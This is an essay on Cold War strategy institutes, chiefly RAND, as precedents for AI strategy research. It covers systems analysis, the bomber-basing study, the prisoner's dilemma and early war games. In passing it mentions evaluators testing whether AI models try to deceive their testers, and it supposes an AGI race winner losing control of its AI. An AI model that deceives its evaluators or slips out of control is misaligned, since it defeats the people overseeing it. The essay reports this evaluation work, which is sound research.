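# Cold War Strategy Institutes as Precedents for AI Strategy Research

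## What the Cold War strategy institutes were

A strategy institute is a standing research body, outside the military chain of command, that advises a government on long-term security choices. The United States set up the first large ones just after the Second World War, when its armed services wanted to keep the help of the civilian scientists who had worked on radar, submarine hunting and the atomic bomb. The best known is the RAND Corporation, which began in 1946 as a project for the Army Air Forces, the predecessor of the US Air Force. RAND and its peers studied bombers, missiles, satellites and the conduct of nuclear war, and several of them still exist. More recently, other organizations have taken up comparable work on artificial intelligence (AI). They advise governments, write scenarios, forecast AI progress or test what current models can do. RAND now does such work too.

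### RAND inside an aircraft company

During the Second World War, civilian analysts practiced operations research, the use of mathematics and field data to improve military operations. Some of their best advice went against military officers' habits. Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* describes how analysts proposed stripping armor from B-29 bombers in the Pacific to save weight, contrary to the Air Forces doctrine that unprotected planes would be easy targets. The lighter, faster bombers returned safely more often.

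General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep such people after the war. In October 1945 he met Donald Douglas, president of the Douglas Aircraft Company, and two of the company's engineers to plan a permanent group. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development*, a 1995 study for the US Congress, the planners had few options because civil service pay would not attract first-rate scientists, few scientists would want to work directly under officers, and a university would probably refuse a highly secret project. That left an existing company, and it helped that Arnold's son had married Douglas's daughter.

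The March 1946 contract gave Douglas $10 million for Project RAND, short for "research and development", to study intercontinental warfare and recommend "preferred techniques and instrumentalities". In a mid-1950s talk, a RAND speaker called "preferred" the key word. RAND and the Air Force took it, as an economist would, to mean the plan or weapon that gives the most capability for a fixed budget or does a fixed job at the lowest cost. The Air Force was therefore paying for comparisons as well as engineering, although RAND's first report, in May 1946, was an engineering design for a satellite.

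The arrangement with Douglas lasted two years. Rival aircraft makers distrusted Douglas because its employees advised the Air Force, their main customer. Douglas's managers believed that the Air Force was withholding orders from the company to look fair. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) adds that RAND's researchers felt out of place in a firm that made its money selling products. In May 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation, helped by a large interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation. It took over the Air Force contract that November, with about 300 employees.

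Over the next dozen years, the Air Force ran into the same conflict of interest with two other contractors, and each time it eventually helped create a nonprofit. This arrangement became standard. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, such an organization agrees not to make a profit, manufacture anything or compete for government work. In return, its sponsor offers a long-term relationship and access to military secrets and companies' private data. Since 1967 these organizations have officially been called "federally funded research and development centers", or FFRDCs. The Defense Department has had more than seventy, of which ten remained in 1995.

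### Staff and departments

The Air Force wanted RAND far from Washington so that officers would not interrupt it with daily requests. According to RAND's anniversary volume, *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), the founders also meant RAND to choose its own research subjects as far as possible. An anniversary volume is likely to emphasize the institution's independence, but Hounshell found supporting evidence in a 1962 memorandum, in which an Air Force official complains somewhat bitterly about having to accept RAND's terms.

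RAND's first recruits were mostly engineers, mathematicians and physicists. John Williams, a mathematician and RAND's fifth hire, persuaded General Curtis LeMay, who then supervised the project, that the study of war needed social scientists too. According to Prasad and Schneider, Williams organized a recruiting conference in New York in 1947. The guests included the political scientist Bernard Brodie, the economist Charles Hitch, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the screenwriter Leo Rosten, and many of them joined RAND. In 1950 the average age of the staff was under thirty. RAND also paid famous people for small amounts of their time. John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, received $200 a month, then an average salary, for the thoughts about war he had while shaving.

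By the mid-1950s RAND had seven technical divisions: aircraft, economics, electronics, mathematics, missiles, nuclear physics and social science. More than a quarter of the professional staff held doctorates. Division heads had their own budgets and could hire whom they liked.

For a large study, RAND assembled a team of specialists from several of these divisions. The team broke the problem into parts, such as the performance of a bomber or the likely accuracy of a missile's guidance, sent each part to the division that knew the subject, and then combined the answers. One specialist could work on several studies at once. The RAND speaker defended the method by arguing that nobody's unsupported intuition about a broad military question deserves trust, because the question depends on technology, logistics, economics and the enemy's choices, and nobody is expert in more than one or two of these.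 Colleagues attacked one another's drafts, and a new idea had to get past a panel of critics that the staff called a "murder board".

Much of the work was secret, but staff wrote about a hundred unclassified papers a year, and RAND placed a selection of its reports in libraries across the country.

Hounshell complains that the best-known histories interpret RAND largely through one celebrated study of bomber bases, which he likens to describing an elephant from its tail. Focusing on that one success probably makes RAND look wiser than its whole output would justify.

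### The other institutes, and temporary panels

RAND's peers differed in how close they were to their sponsors and how freely they could choose their own questions. The Army set up its Operations Research Office (ORO) in 1948 under a contract with Johns Hopkins University. ORO's researchers expected to study every aspect of warfare, but the Army mainly wanted help with logistics and supply, and the two never quite agreed. *Operations Research Office/RAC*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, lists 197 staff in 1960, with degrees in subjects from applied mathematics to zoology. More than a hundred ORO staff and consultants had worked in Japan and Korea during and just after the Korean War. They tried to inspect every destroyed enemy tank on the ground to learn what had stopped it. RAND sent some analysts to the same theater, but it focused on the longer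 term.

The Navy's analysts stayed closest to daily operations, with a central office in the Pentagon and field teams at the major commands.

The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG) had to judge between the claims that the Army, Navy and Air Force each made for their own weapons. Its founding directive, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Documenting the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group*, called for "rigorous, unprejudiced and independent analyses". Officers and civilian officials worked together on its staff. By the mid-1950s there was wide concern that WSEG was performing poorly, so the Defense Department turned to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a new nonprofit under a group of universities, to recruit better scientists and support WSEG.

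Two of the peers began as private initiatives. Herman Kahn, a RAND analyst who wrote about nuclear war, left to found the Hudson Institute because he feared that RAND was becoming a captive of its client. He called RAND the "loyal opposition" and himself the disloyal opposition. In London, the Institute for Strategic Studies grew out of a conference on nuclear weapons that churchmen, politicians, retired officers and journalists held at Brighton in 1957. The historian Michael Howard recalled in *A Historical Sensibility* that the politician Denis Healey asked the Ford Foundation for a couple of thousand dollars to keep the discussion going, and that the foundation gave twenty thousand, which its representative said was the least it ever gave.

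| Institute | Founder and date | Sponsor | Task | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations Research Office | US Army, with Johns Hopkins University, 1948 | US Army | Operations research on tactics, weapons and logistics | Lost its contract in 1961; its successor, the Research Analysis Corporation, sold its assets in 1972 |
| Weapons Systems Evaluation Group | US defense leadership, 1948 | Joint Chiefs of Staff and Secretary of Defense | Judging the services' competing weapons | Closed in 1976 |
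| Institute for Defense Analyses | Defense Department, with a group of universities, 1956 | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Scientific staff for WSEG, later wider defense research | Still an FFRDC |
| Navy operations analysts | US Navy, 1942; under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1945 | US Navy | Improving naval operations, later long-range studies | Part of the Center for Naval Analyses since 1962, still at work |
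| Hudson Institute | Herman Kahn, Max Singer and Oscar Ruebhausen, 1961 | At first largely military research contracts | Unconventional thinking about the future | Moved toward domestic questions, then back to foreign policy; now in Washington |
| Institute for Strategic Studies | Organizers of the Brighton conference, 1958 | Ford Foundation | Public debate on nuclear weapons and arms control | Now the International Institute for Strategic Studies |

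Two of these fit the definition of a strategy institute only loosely. WSEG was an office inside the Defense Department. The London institute had no government client and worked through conferences, a journal and the young diplomats who came to its discussions.

Governments also took advice from temporary panels, which met to answer one question, reported and broke up. A famous example is the Gaither Committee, a group of outside experts that advised President Dwight Eisenhower on defense against nuclear attack in 1957. Panels and institutes often informed each other's work. In 1953 RAND staff briefed the Teapot Committee, a panel on missile programs led by von Neumann, whom RAND was also paying. The committee reported in February 1954 that the United States could develop an intercontinental missile by 1960. RAND had issued a study with a similar conclusion two days earlier, but the agreement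 is weaker evidence than it looks because RAND had briefed the committee. Panels also had a weakness as forecasters, because nobody was responsible for checking their predictions after they broke up.

### Why a vulnerable force might invite attack

Most of this work concerned deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it could gain. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. Second-strike capability is the ability to survive such an attack and still retaliate. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, and the total number of weapons is a poor guide to that capability.

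An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a country keeps 100 bombers on 10 airfields, and its rival has 30 bombers, each with an even chance of reaching an airfield and destroying everything on it. The rival can send three bombers against each field. A field survives only if all three fail, which happens one time in eight, so on average 12 or 13 of the country's bombers survive. If the country instead spreads its 100 bombers over 50 airfields, two to a field, the rival can attack at most 30 fields and will destroy about 15, leaving about 70 bombers to strike back.

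In the concentrated case, a rival that thinks war is near has a strong reason to start it, because waiting means facing 100 bombers instead of a dozen. The bombers' owner can see this too and may decide to launch them first. Each side's fear of attack then gives the other a reason to attack first, even if neither wanted a war.

The American force of the early 1950s had something of this weakness. It belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that held the nuclear bombers and, later, the land-based long-range missiles. SAC's first jet bombers had such a short range that many had to use bases near the Soviet Union, where an attack could arrive with little or no warning. According to RAND's anniversary volume, Air Force planners assumed that they would somehow learn of an attack in time to launch first. The intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry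 a nuclear warhead between continents, made that assumption harder to hold because it cut flight time from hours to about half an hour.

Calculations like these require a figure for the enemy's forces, which the Soviet Union did not publish. The US government's official figures came from National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), in which the intelligence agencies gave their joint judgment on a question and recorded dissents in footnotes. Outside analysts could not always see the evidence behind these judgments. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that secrecy rules sometimes denied research centers information that would have helped their studies.

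### The organizations that study AI now

AI strategy organizations study how governments and companies should act as AI grows more capable. Several, including RAND, chiefly advise on policy. RAND's *Our History* records that six of the twenty chapters in the first scholarly book on AI, published in 1963, had first appeared as RAND reports. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI do similar work. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was the founding director of the Georgetown center.

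Other AI strategy organizations write scenarios, detailed stories of one possible future that help people test their plans. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in 2025, and the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has players act out such futures in the game *Intelligence Rising*.

An AI forecasting organization measures AI progress or predicts its course with dates or probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and experienced forecasters, while Metaculus pools predictions from its website's users. METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute concentrate on measurement. They give a model tasks and record what it can do, or whether it tries to deceive its testers. Epoch AI both tests models and projects trends in the computing power behind them.

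The AI Security Institute has a fairly close Cold War relative in WSEG, which also sat inside a government and checked other people's claims about powerful technology. RAND's old position is harder to match. The Air Force paid for RAND's research, owned the bombers, and held most of the secrets that the research required. Today the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, own what outside researchers want to study, but much of the money for studying it comes from elsewhere. Nobody can copy RAND exactly, so anyone who wants to borrow from it has to work out which features of the old institutes produced good advice and which produced error.

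## Systems analysis: one study that failed and one that succeeded

RAND's best-known method was systems analysis, which compared whole alternatives for reaching a goal by their modeled cost and effect, and left the goal itself open to question. It grew out of wartime operations research, which took more of the problem as given. The analysts who wanted to strip armor from the B-29, for example, accepted the bomber and its mission. A systems analyst could also ask whether the Air Force should buy a different bomber, base it elsewhere or give it different targets. RAND's first large systems analysis, completed in about 1950, was of little use to the Air Force. Its 1954 study of bomber bases was much more useful, probably because the team took on a narrower problem and chose a better measure of success.

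### The steps of the method

Fisher and Walker write in *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation* that the purpose of systems analysis is to sharpen a decision-maker's intuition and judgment. An invented everyday example shows the steps of such an analysis.

Suppose a town wants better protection from fire. The analyst first states an objective, such as getting fire engines to burning buildings faster, and then lists alternatives: a new firehouse, more engines at the existing ones, or a better dispatching system. The analyst then models each alternative's cost over several years, including wages and repairs, and its effect, measured here as the average number of minutes saved.

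The analyst then needs a criterion to rank the options by cost and effect. One can fix the effect and look for the cheapest way to save two minutes, or fix the budget and look for the largest saving in time. Ranking by the ratio of effect to cost is riskier. Moving one parked engine to a better corner might save five seconds for almost nothing, which is an excellent ratio, but the town's engines would still be slow to arrive.

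The analyst also varies the assumptions to see whether the ranking changes. The new firehouse might rank first only if the town keeps growing. The results can also cast doubt on the objective. If most victims die before anyone calls the fire department, faster engines will save few lives, and the town should be comparing firehouses with smoke alarms. The analyst then starts again with fewer deaths as the new objective and a longer list of alternatives.

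Quade and Boucher (1968), in *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, divide the same work into formulation, search, evaluation and interpretation. Their book grew out of courses that RAND gave to military officers and defense officials. The first common fallacy it lists is paying too little attention to formulating the problem, a mistake RAND had made itself and learned from.

### Edwin Paxson's bombing study

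Edwin Paxson was one of several mathematicians who came to RAND from wartime research for the government. His team looked for the best way for the Air Force to bomb the Soviet Union with atomic weapons. According to Hounshell, they evaluated more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find the most damage per dollar in a single-strike campaign. They finished in the tense period after the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, years earlier than the US military had predicted. The work needed more computing power than anyone had at the time, and Fisher and Walker count it among the reasons for JOHNNIAC, the computer RAND had running by 1954.

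The team recommended a huge fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers much like those of the Second World War, along with decoys to confuse the Soviet defenses. It presumably reasoned that if only damage per dollar mattered, the Air Force could afford to lose many planes as long as each cost little, and every extra plane would give the defenders another target. Planning for a single strike strengthened the case for cheap bombers, because a plane that returned safely would add nothing to the damage counted.

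Air Force officers, most of whom were pilots, hated the study. They wanted an advanced new bomber, and some of their hostility may have come from attachment to fast aircraft. But they also had good reasons to doubt the result. Judging a campaign only by damage per dollar sets no limit on how many crews it may lose. Paxson's team had also ignored the tiny American stock of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that atomic bombs require.

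Some invented numbers show how much that omission could matter. Suppose a cheap bomber costs $1 million and has a 40 percent chance of reaching its target, while an advanced one costs $4 million and has an 80 percent chance. With $100 million and plenty of bombs, the Air Force can buy 100 cheap bombers and deliver 40 bombs, or buy 25 advanced ones and deliver 20. If the country has only 25 bombs, however, the cheap bombers deliver about 10 (though decoys might raise that figure somewhat), while the advanced ones still deliver 20. The ranking changes because the main constraint is now the supply of bombs rather than the budget.

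This is the criterion problem. An analyst can calculate perfectly and still rank the alternatives by the wrong measure. Testing 400,000 combinations doesn't help, because the same mistake affects every one of them. RAND's staff called this the "specification problem" and wrote a great deal about it, asking what they were optimizing, what they should be optimizing, and whether anyone could find an optimum in something as large and uncertain as a nuclear war.

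Fisher and Walker judge Paxson's study more favorably. They call it the first major application of systems analysis and the source of the term, and credit it with stimulating work on game theory and on dynamic programming, a mathematical technique for making a series of linked decisions. They do not mention that the Air Force rejected the study. Both accounts can be right, since a study can give poor advice and still lead to better analytical tools.

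RAND tried again with a broad study of air defense, which also failed, by Hounshell's account. RAND then gave up its search for a general science of air warfare. An internal document proposed instead "selecting key component problems in which large payoffs may exist". One of these problems was where to base the bombers.

### From bases to the whole bombing system

Albert Wohlstetter led the new study. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954, RAND R-266) started from the force that the Air Force planned to have in 1956. Most of that force would be about 1,600 B-47s, medium-sized jet bombers that could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling. But Soviet industrial targets lay between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from bases in the United States. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of the B-47s at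 home in peacetime and move nearly all of them overseas as soon as war began.

The plan called for 82 overseas bases. About 32 would be operating bases, where bombers would stay between missions for the rest of the war, and most of the others were for short stops. The B-47s would spend several days at the overseas bases before their first attack. The Soviet Union's light bombers could reach a third of the operating bases, and its medium bombers could reach all of them. Most of the overseas bases stood within 100 miles of the sea, which made them easy to supply but hard to warn of an attack, because American radar covered the ocean poorly. In the United States, the Air Force parked its planes close together to save on construction costs, and the buildings generally stood near the point where an enemy would aim a bomb to hit the planes.

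Wohlstetter's team examined the plan itself as well as the cost of building at different sites, which could be five times as high in the Arctic as elsewhere. They treated each base as part of a bombing system whose performance depended on the base's distance from four things: the targets, the best places to enter Soviet defenses, supplies in the United States, and the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack it. A base near the Soviet Union gives American bombers a short flight to their targets, but it is also an equally short flight away for Soviet bombers.

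The question became which combination of bases, bombers and tankers could destroy a fixed set of targets at the lowest cost while the Soviet Union was attacking the bombers. In most of the calculations, the targets were 100 aiming points that covered much of Soviet steel, petroleum and engine production, and the Air Force had two months to destroy most of them. The team also calculated how many targets each system could destroy on a fixed budget. They allowed for the force size needed to give crews an acceptable chance of survival.

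They compared four main systems, all of which used the same bombers and kept most of them in the United States in peacetime.

| System | Where bombers stay between strikes | How they reach the targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Close to the Soviet Union, with stronger defenses than the Air Force had planned | Short flights with some tankers | Second cheapest against a small Soviet attack, much more expensive against a large one |
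| Intermediate overseas bases | Farther from the Soviet Union but outside the United States | Longer flights with more tankers | Most expensive |
| Air refueling | United States | Tankers refuel them in flight | Safe on the ground but very expensive |
| Ground refueling | United States | Short stops at overseas bases, with some tankers | Cheapest |

### The price of distance

Keeping all the bombers at home to protect them meant refueling them in the air, and Wohlstetter's team found that the cost of doing this rose steeply with distance, because each additional tanker added less range than the one before. Extending the B-47's radius to 3,600 nautical miles tripled the cost of the system, extending it to 4,200 miles multiplied the cost by five, and extending it to 5,200 miles multiplied it by ten. Buying and supporting a landing strip with fuel was far cheaper, adding about 15 percent to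 the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s, not counting the cost of defending the strip. Stationing the wing overseas permanently would have raised its peacetime cost by more than half.

In a summer campaign to destroy 80 percent of the industrial targets, air refueling cost more than three times as much as ground refueling. Geography accounted for some of the difference. The shortest routes from the United States cross the Arctic, where there is little darkness in summer, and Soviet fighters were much more dangerous by day. Bombers that refueled at bases to the south could cross the Soviet border at night with hardly any detour. They could also come from several directions, so the Soviet Union would have to spread its fighters along its whole border instead of concentrating them in the north.

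### What a Soviet attack would do

The team then estimated what a Soviet attack would do to bombers on the ground. They assumed that the Soviet Union would mostly use the TU-4, a propeller-driven bomber that could reach the United States on a one-way flight, and 40-kiloton atomic bombs, two to three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One such bomb, dropped with ordinary accuracy, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 percent of the aircraft exposed on most bases.

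American bases were therefore in danger too. The team estimated that a single mass attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers if they had too little warning to take off. With adequate warning, the loss would fall below 20 percent. Some bases near the coasts and the Canadian border would have had less than an hour of warning.

Much of what the team proposed was therefore meant to get the bombers off the ground. They wanted more radar, skeleton crews always on hand at bases with poor warning, and taxiways for towing away planes that could not fly. They also suggested that an unusual number of unidentified aircraft on the radar should automatically trigger an evacuation, and that the trigger could be sensitive enough to send the planes up two or three times a year as practice. This meant accepting false alarms, so it was important that they also wanted to separate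 the plan for saving the bombers from the plan for sending them to war.

Overseas operating bases had no such remedy, because warning would come too late and the Soviet Union could attack repeatedly. Moving the bases farther back helped against conventional bombing, which takes many raids, but helped little against nuclear weapons, which need only one. Bombers that stopped only to refuel would be on the ground for two or three hours at a base near Soviet territory. The team proposed building more of these refueling bases than traffic required, using them irregularly and parking dummy B-47s on them, so that a Soviet attack would probably hit a base with no real bombers on it.

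Wohlstetter's team thought that operating the bombers in many small units would cost more than it saved once evacuation worked, and that without evacuation it would fail as soon as the Soviet Union built more bombs. But they liked the idea of spare airfields for emergencies. Prasad and Schneider incorrectly write that the study recommended dispersing the bombers among several bases in the United States.

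### Cost per bomber and cost per surviving bomber

The choice of criterion mattered as much here as it had in Paxson's study. In an invented example, an air force has $1 billion to spend on one of two plans. A bomber at a forward base costs $10 million, including its share of the base. A bomber based at home and refueled abroad costs $20 million.

| | Forward bases | Home bases |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per bomber | $10 million | $20 million |
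| Bombers bought | 100 | 50 |
| Survivors of a heavy attack | 20 | 40 |
| Cost per survivor, heavy attack | $50 million | $25 million |
| Survivors of a light attack | 60 | 45 |
| Cost per survivor, light attack | $17 million | $22 million |

Forward bases cost half as much per bomber as home bases. After a heavy attack, however, they cost twice as much per surviving bomber, because only one forward bomber in five survives, compared with four in five at home. The cost per survivor is the cost per bomber divided by the share that survives, so a plan that costs twice as much per bomber is better if its bombers survive at more than twice the rate. Home bombers don't have that advantage in a light attack, so an analyst who correctly compared costs per survivor but assumed a weak enemy would still have chosen the forward bases.

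Wohlstetter's team found this kind of effect when they modeled better defenses for the overseas bases. Additional fighters, radar and shelters raised the cost of each bomber by 30 percent but cut the cost of each surviving bomber by 35 percent, which implies that the defenses doubled the share of bombers that survived. An officer who looked only at the purchase budget would have rejected the defenses.

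Even with such defenses, the advanced overseas bases could not match ground refueling. When the team assumed that the Soviet Union used 30 bombs of 100 kilotons each and 200 bombers, the overseas bases cost more than ground refueling but less than air refueling. With 120 bombs and 400 bombers, they cost as much as air refueling. The assumed number of Soviet bombs thus had the most effect on how bad the overseas bases looked. It affected ground refueling much less, and ground refueling remained the cheapest system in every case the team tried. The team also raised the number of Soviet bombs above what the planners in the model expected, and ground refueling again did best, losing less of its striking power than the other systems.

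Several of the team's simplifications favored the systems they rejected. They assumed that refueling a bomber several times in the air would work, and made no allowance for planes lost in the attempt. They let the air-refueled and overseas systems hold bombers back to save money, although Air Force doctrine called for using nearly all of them at once. Quade and Boucher call this technique "a fortiori analysis" in their chapter on uncertainty. If an option loses under assumptions that favor it, it is unlikely to win under more realistic ones. This makes the ranking of the systems much more believable than any single cost figure in the report.

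The team acknowledged in its report that many parts of the preferred system were already in the Air Force's program, and that by early 1954 planners had begun to shift some B-47s toward refueling overseas. According to Prasad and Schneider, LeMay, by then the head of SAC, resisted the recommendations, but Defense Secretary Charles Wilson eventually accepted them.

### Objections, and what practitioners answered

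A common complaint is that analysts leave out whatever they cannot count. Fisher and Walker largely concede this, writing that the typical study of the 1950s and early 1960s often omitted political, psychological and organizational effects. The bases study has a chapter on foreign politics, but the team concluded that the Air Force had enough possible sites to guard against political trouble, and so could choose between home and overseas systems by cost and effectiveness.

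The team's criterion was the cost of destroying factories, but the report notes that officials described the bombers' main purpose as deterrence, and that the best force for deterring a war may not be the best one for winning it. The team also left open the larger question of what destroying those targets would achieve, and said plainly that they had not tried to answer it. RAND's *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis*, an internal working paper, makes the same admission in its title. The little answer concerned which targets the bombers could reach, and the big questions concerned what bombing them would do to the course of a war. The choice of criterion probably did limited harm in this case, since a force that survives an attack is useful for both deterrence and bombing factories, but the method did not guarantee that the same force would suit both goals.

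Edward Quade, the RAND mathematician who did most to teach systems analysis, thought it should use more than numbers. The book he edited includes chapters on scenarios and on eliciting expert judgment, and he and Boucher argue in the preface that analysis is useful even where quantities are lacking. A later RAND study for the Dutch government suggests one way to do this. Fisher and Walker describe how the analysts compared three flood-protection plans for an estuary by their effects on seven things, including ecology, fishing, shipping and the national economy. In 1976 the Dutch parliament chose a storm barrier with movable gates, based largely on that comparison. Listing the effects separately leaves politicians to decide how to weigh fish against money, which is arguably their job.

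A second complaint is that the analyst has to invent the opponent. Wohlstetter's team wrote that they had no reliable knowledge of what the Soviet Union would be able to do in 1956. They made their imaginary enemy fairly clever, able to move his fighters to meet each American system and armed with either many bombs or few. But he attacked mainly with bombers, which radar could detect in advance, and the case for keeping aircraft in the United States relied on that warning. The team recognized that an attack from a submarine close to the coast could come without it. They were less alert to long-range missiles, which they did not expect to make a bomber's range less important for another ten years. Only two months earlier, other RAND analysts had concluded that the United States could build an ICBM by 1960. A later RAND study found that Soviet bombers and missiles could also destroy the American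 bomber force at its bases in the United States.

Even the value of dispersal depends on the attacker. In 2021, Vick and Ashby's *Winning the Battle of the Airfields* reviewed seventy years of RAND's research on air bases and concluded that spreading aircraft out was worth considering again. Vick and Ashby write that dispersal is often easier than other forms of protection and does not require massive investment in bases that the next war may not need. Wohlstetter's team, by contrast, had worried about an enemy who could add one more atomic bomb for each additional base.

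Critics also object that models' results look more certain than they are. A statement that one system costs 320 percent as much as another sounds like a measurement, although it depends on dozens of guesses. Quade and Boucher's list of pitfalls includes attending to statistical uncertainty while neglecting larger uncertainties, and letting a model replace the decision-maker. They also list the lack of a satisfactory way to predict the future as a limitation of the method. For an analyst who has to advise anyway, their book recommends varying the assumptions, paying for better information, delaying a decision where possible and buying equipment flexible enough to suit several futures. These steps show a decision-maker which guesses matter, though they don't make the guesses correct.

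Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economists, defended systems analysis on more basic grounds. He and his colleague Roland McKean argued that the economical use of scarce resources should be central to defense planning, a view Robert McNamara adopted as Secretary of Defense. By this reasoning, a government with a limited budget is already choosing between bombers and radar, whether or not anyone has written down the reasons. A written comparison at least gives critics something to check, as the missing fissile material in Paxson's study shows. Quade and Boucher went further, claiming that systems analysis gives better results than any alternative. That claim is hard to test because no one can observe the same defense department both with and without analysts.

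The method applies easily to AI policy, but its results there also depend on the assumed opponent. A government might want to stop thieves from copying a powerful AI model that a company runs in ten data centers. It could pay for better security at all ten, or it could pay the company to keep the model in two heavily guarded ones and serve its customers more slowly. Better security everywhere may be the cheaper way to stop ordinary criminals. But if the likely thief is a foreign intelligence service that can get past the improved security, most of that money is wasted, and the two guarded sites may be the better choice despite costing more. The analyst can calculate the costs of both plans quite well, but which plan is better depends on how capable the thief is, which the analyst is least likely to know.

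## Game theory, war games and scenarios

Wohlstetter's team had to invent a Soviet opponent and decide how he would attack. Other RAND staff tried other ways of thinking about an opponent, which people often confuse with one another. In game theory, a branch of mathematics, the analyst lists each side's options and how much it values every outcome, then calculates what rational players would do. In a war game, people play the different sides and make their decisions. In a scenario, the author decides what every side does.

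### The prisoner's dilemma

In the most famous problem in game theory, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal for confessing. The prison terms below are invented.

| | Second prisoner stays silent | Second prisoner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First prisoner stays silent | 1 year each | First gets 10 years, second goes free |
| First prisoner confesses | First goes free, second gets 10 years | 5 years each |

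In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Two self-interested prisoners will therefore both confess and serve five years, although they would have served one if both had stayed silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S. T is the payoff for defecting (here, confessing) against a partner who cooperates, R is the payoff to each if both cooperate, P is the payoff to each if both defect, and S is the payoff for cooperating with a partner who defects. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

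In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at RAND wanted to know whether real players would end up at a game's equilibrium. They deliberately chose a game, now called the prisoner's dilemma, in which doing so would cost the players money. Two colleagues played 100 rounds for pennies, communicating only through their choices. One was the economist Armen Alchian and the other a mathematician, according to a second-hand story that Econlib (2013) reprinted. The payoffs favored the mathematician. Albert Tucker, also a mathematician, later made up the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

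| | Mathematician cooperates | Mathematician defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | Alchian gains ½¢, mathematician gains 1¢ | Alchian loses 1¢, mathematician gains 2¢ |
| Alchian defects | Alchian gains 1¢, mathematician loses 1¢ | Alchian gains nothing, mathematician gains ½¢ |

If both men had defected every time, as the theory predicted, Alchian would have earned nothing and the mathematician 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. Roth (1993) reports in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that they earned 40 and 65 cents. According to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Alchian cooperated 68 times and the mathematician 78. Together, the earnings and cooperation counts imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14.

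The mathematician tried cooperating first, and Alchian was slow to follow. Alchian still defected now and then because he resented earning less, and the mathematician would punish him on the next move. "The stinker," the mathematician wrote in his log. They both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both did in round 100, when neither could retaliate.

Flood and Dresher took this as evidence that people do not generally play equilibrium strategies. They thought a tendency to split the difference explained the results better, and in *Some Experimental Games* (1958) Flood proposed adding such a principle to the theory. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, objected that they had really tested one long game with 100 moves, in which players can reward and punish each other. Strictly, the theory still predicts constant defection in that game. Both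 players should defect in round 100 because neither can be punished afterwards, which makes round 99 effectively the last, and so on back to the start. But Nash thought a hundred steps were too many for anyone to reason through. He pointed out that cooperating until the other player defects, and then always defecting, is very nearly an equilibrium, and becomes a true one if nobody knows when the game will end. He would have tested the original prediction by rotating the partners.

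Nash was probably right about what the experiment had tested. But his answer was also a large concession, because the strict equilibrium poorly predicted what these two men did, and he had to replace it with a looser guess about how people approximate one. Later experiments did not settle how much people cooperate. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, discussed recent experiments that found little cooperation, described techniques that had produced more, and attributed the contradiction to differences in method.

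Anyone who applies game theory to policy also has to supply the payoffs, which the mathematics cannot determine. RAND's 2025 newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* opens with the prisoner's dilemma before turning to competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The prisoner's dilemma fits this competition only if each country would rather win alone than have both hold back. If leaders think the winner would probably lose control of its AI, they may prefer joint restraint even to winning. Each country would then hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, so the obstacle would be mistrust rather than the temptation to win alone.

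RAND also relied on game theory less than its reputation suggests. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, Emery (2021) quotes Wohlstetter, who called the popular picture of RAND scientists using game theory to reach authoritative decisions "a vast exaggeration".

### Two Cold War games

In the mid-1950s RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists each built a game about the Cold War. In the mathematicians' game, which came first, the players between them ran 19 countries with simple economies that traded five commodities, and rules determined the effect of each move. One rule specified that a hydrogen bomb attack destroyed half of a country's capital and 30 percent of its population. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted expert judgment to shape the rules but not the play, where a person would act as "something like an analogue computer". In one game the United States and the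 Soviet Union began by attacking each other with hydrogen bombs, and the player running the Middle East then occupied both countries.

The social scientists found this design ridiculous. Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and their colleagues made a rival game and played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds lasted a few days each. About a dozen RAND staff worked half-time on the third for four weeks, and 13 people worked nearly full-time on the fourth for a month. Three of the 13 were senior State Department diplomats. The players had all spent time in the country they represented, and many knew members of its ruling groups.

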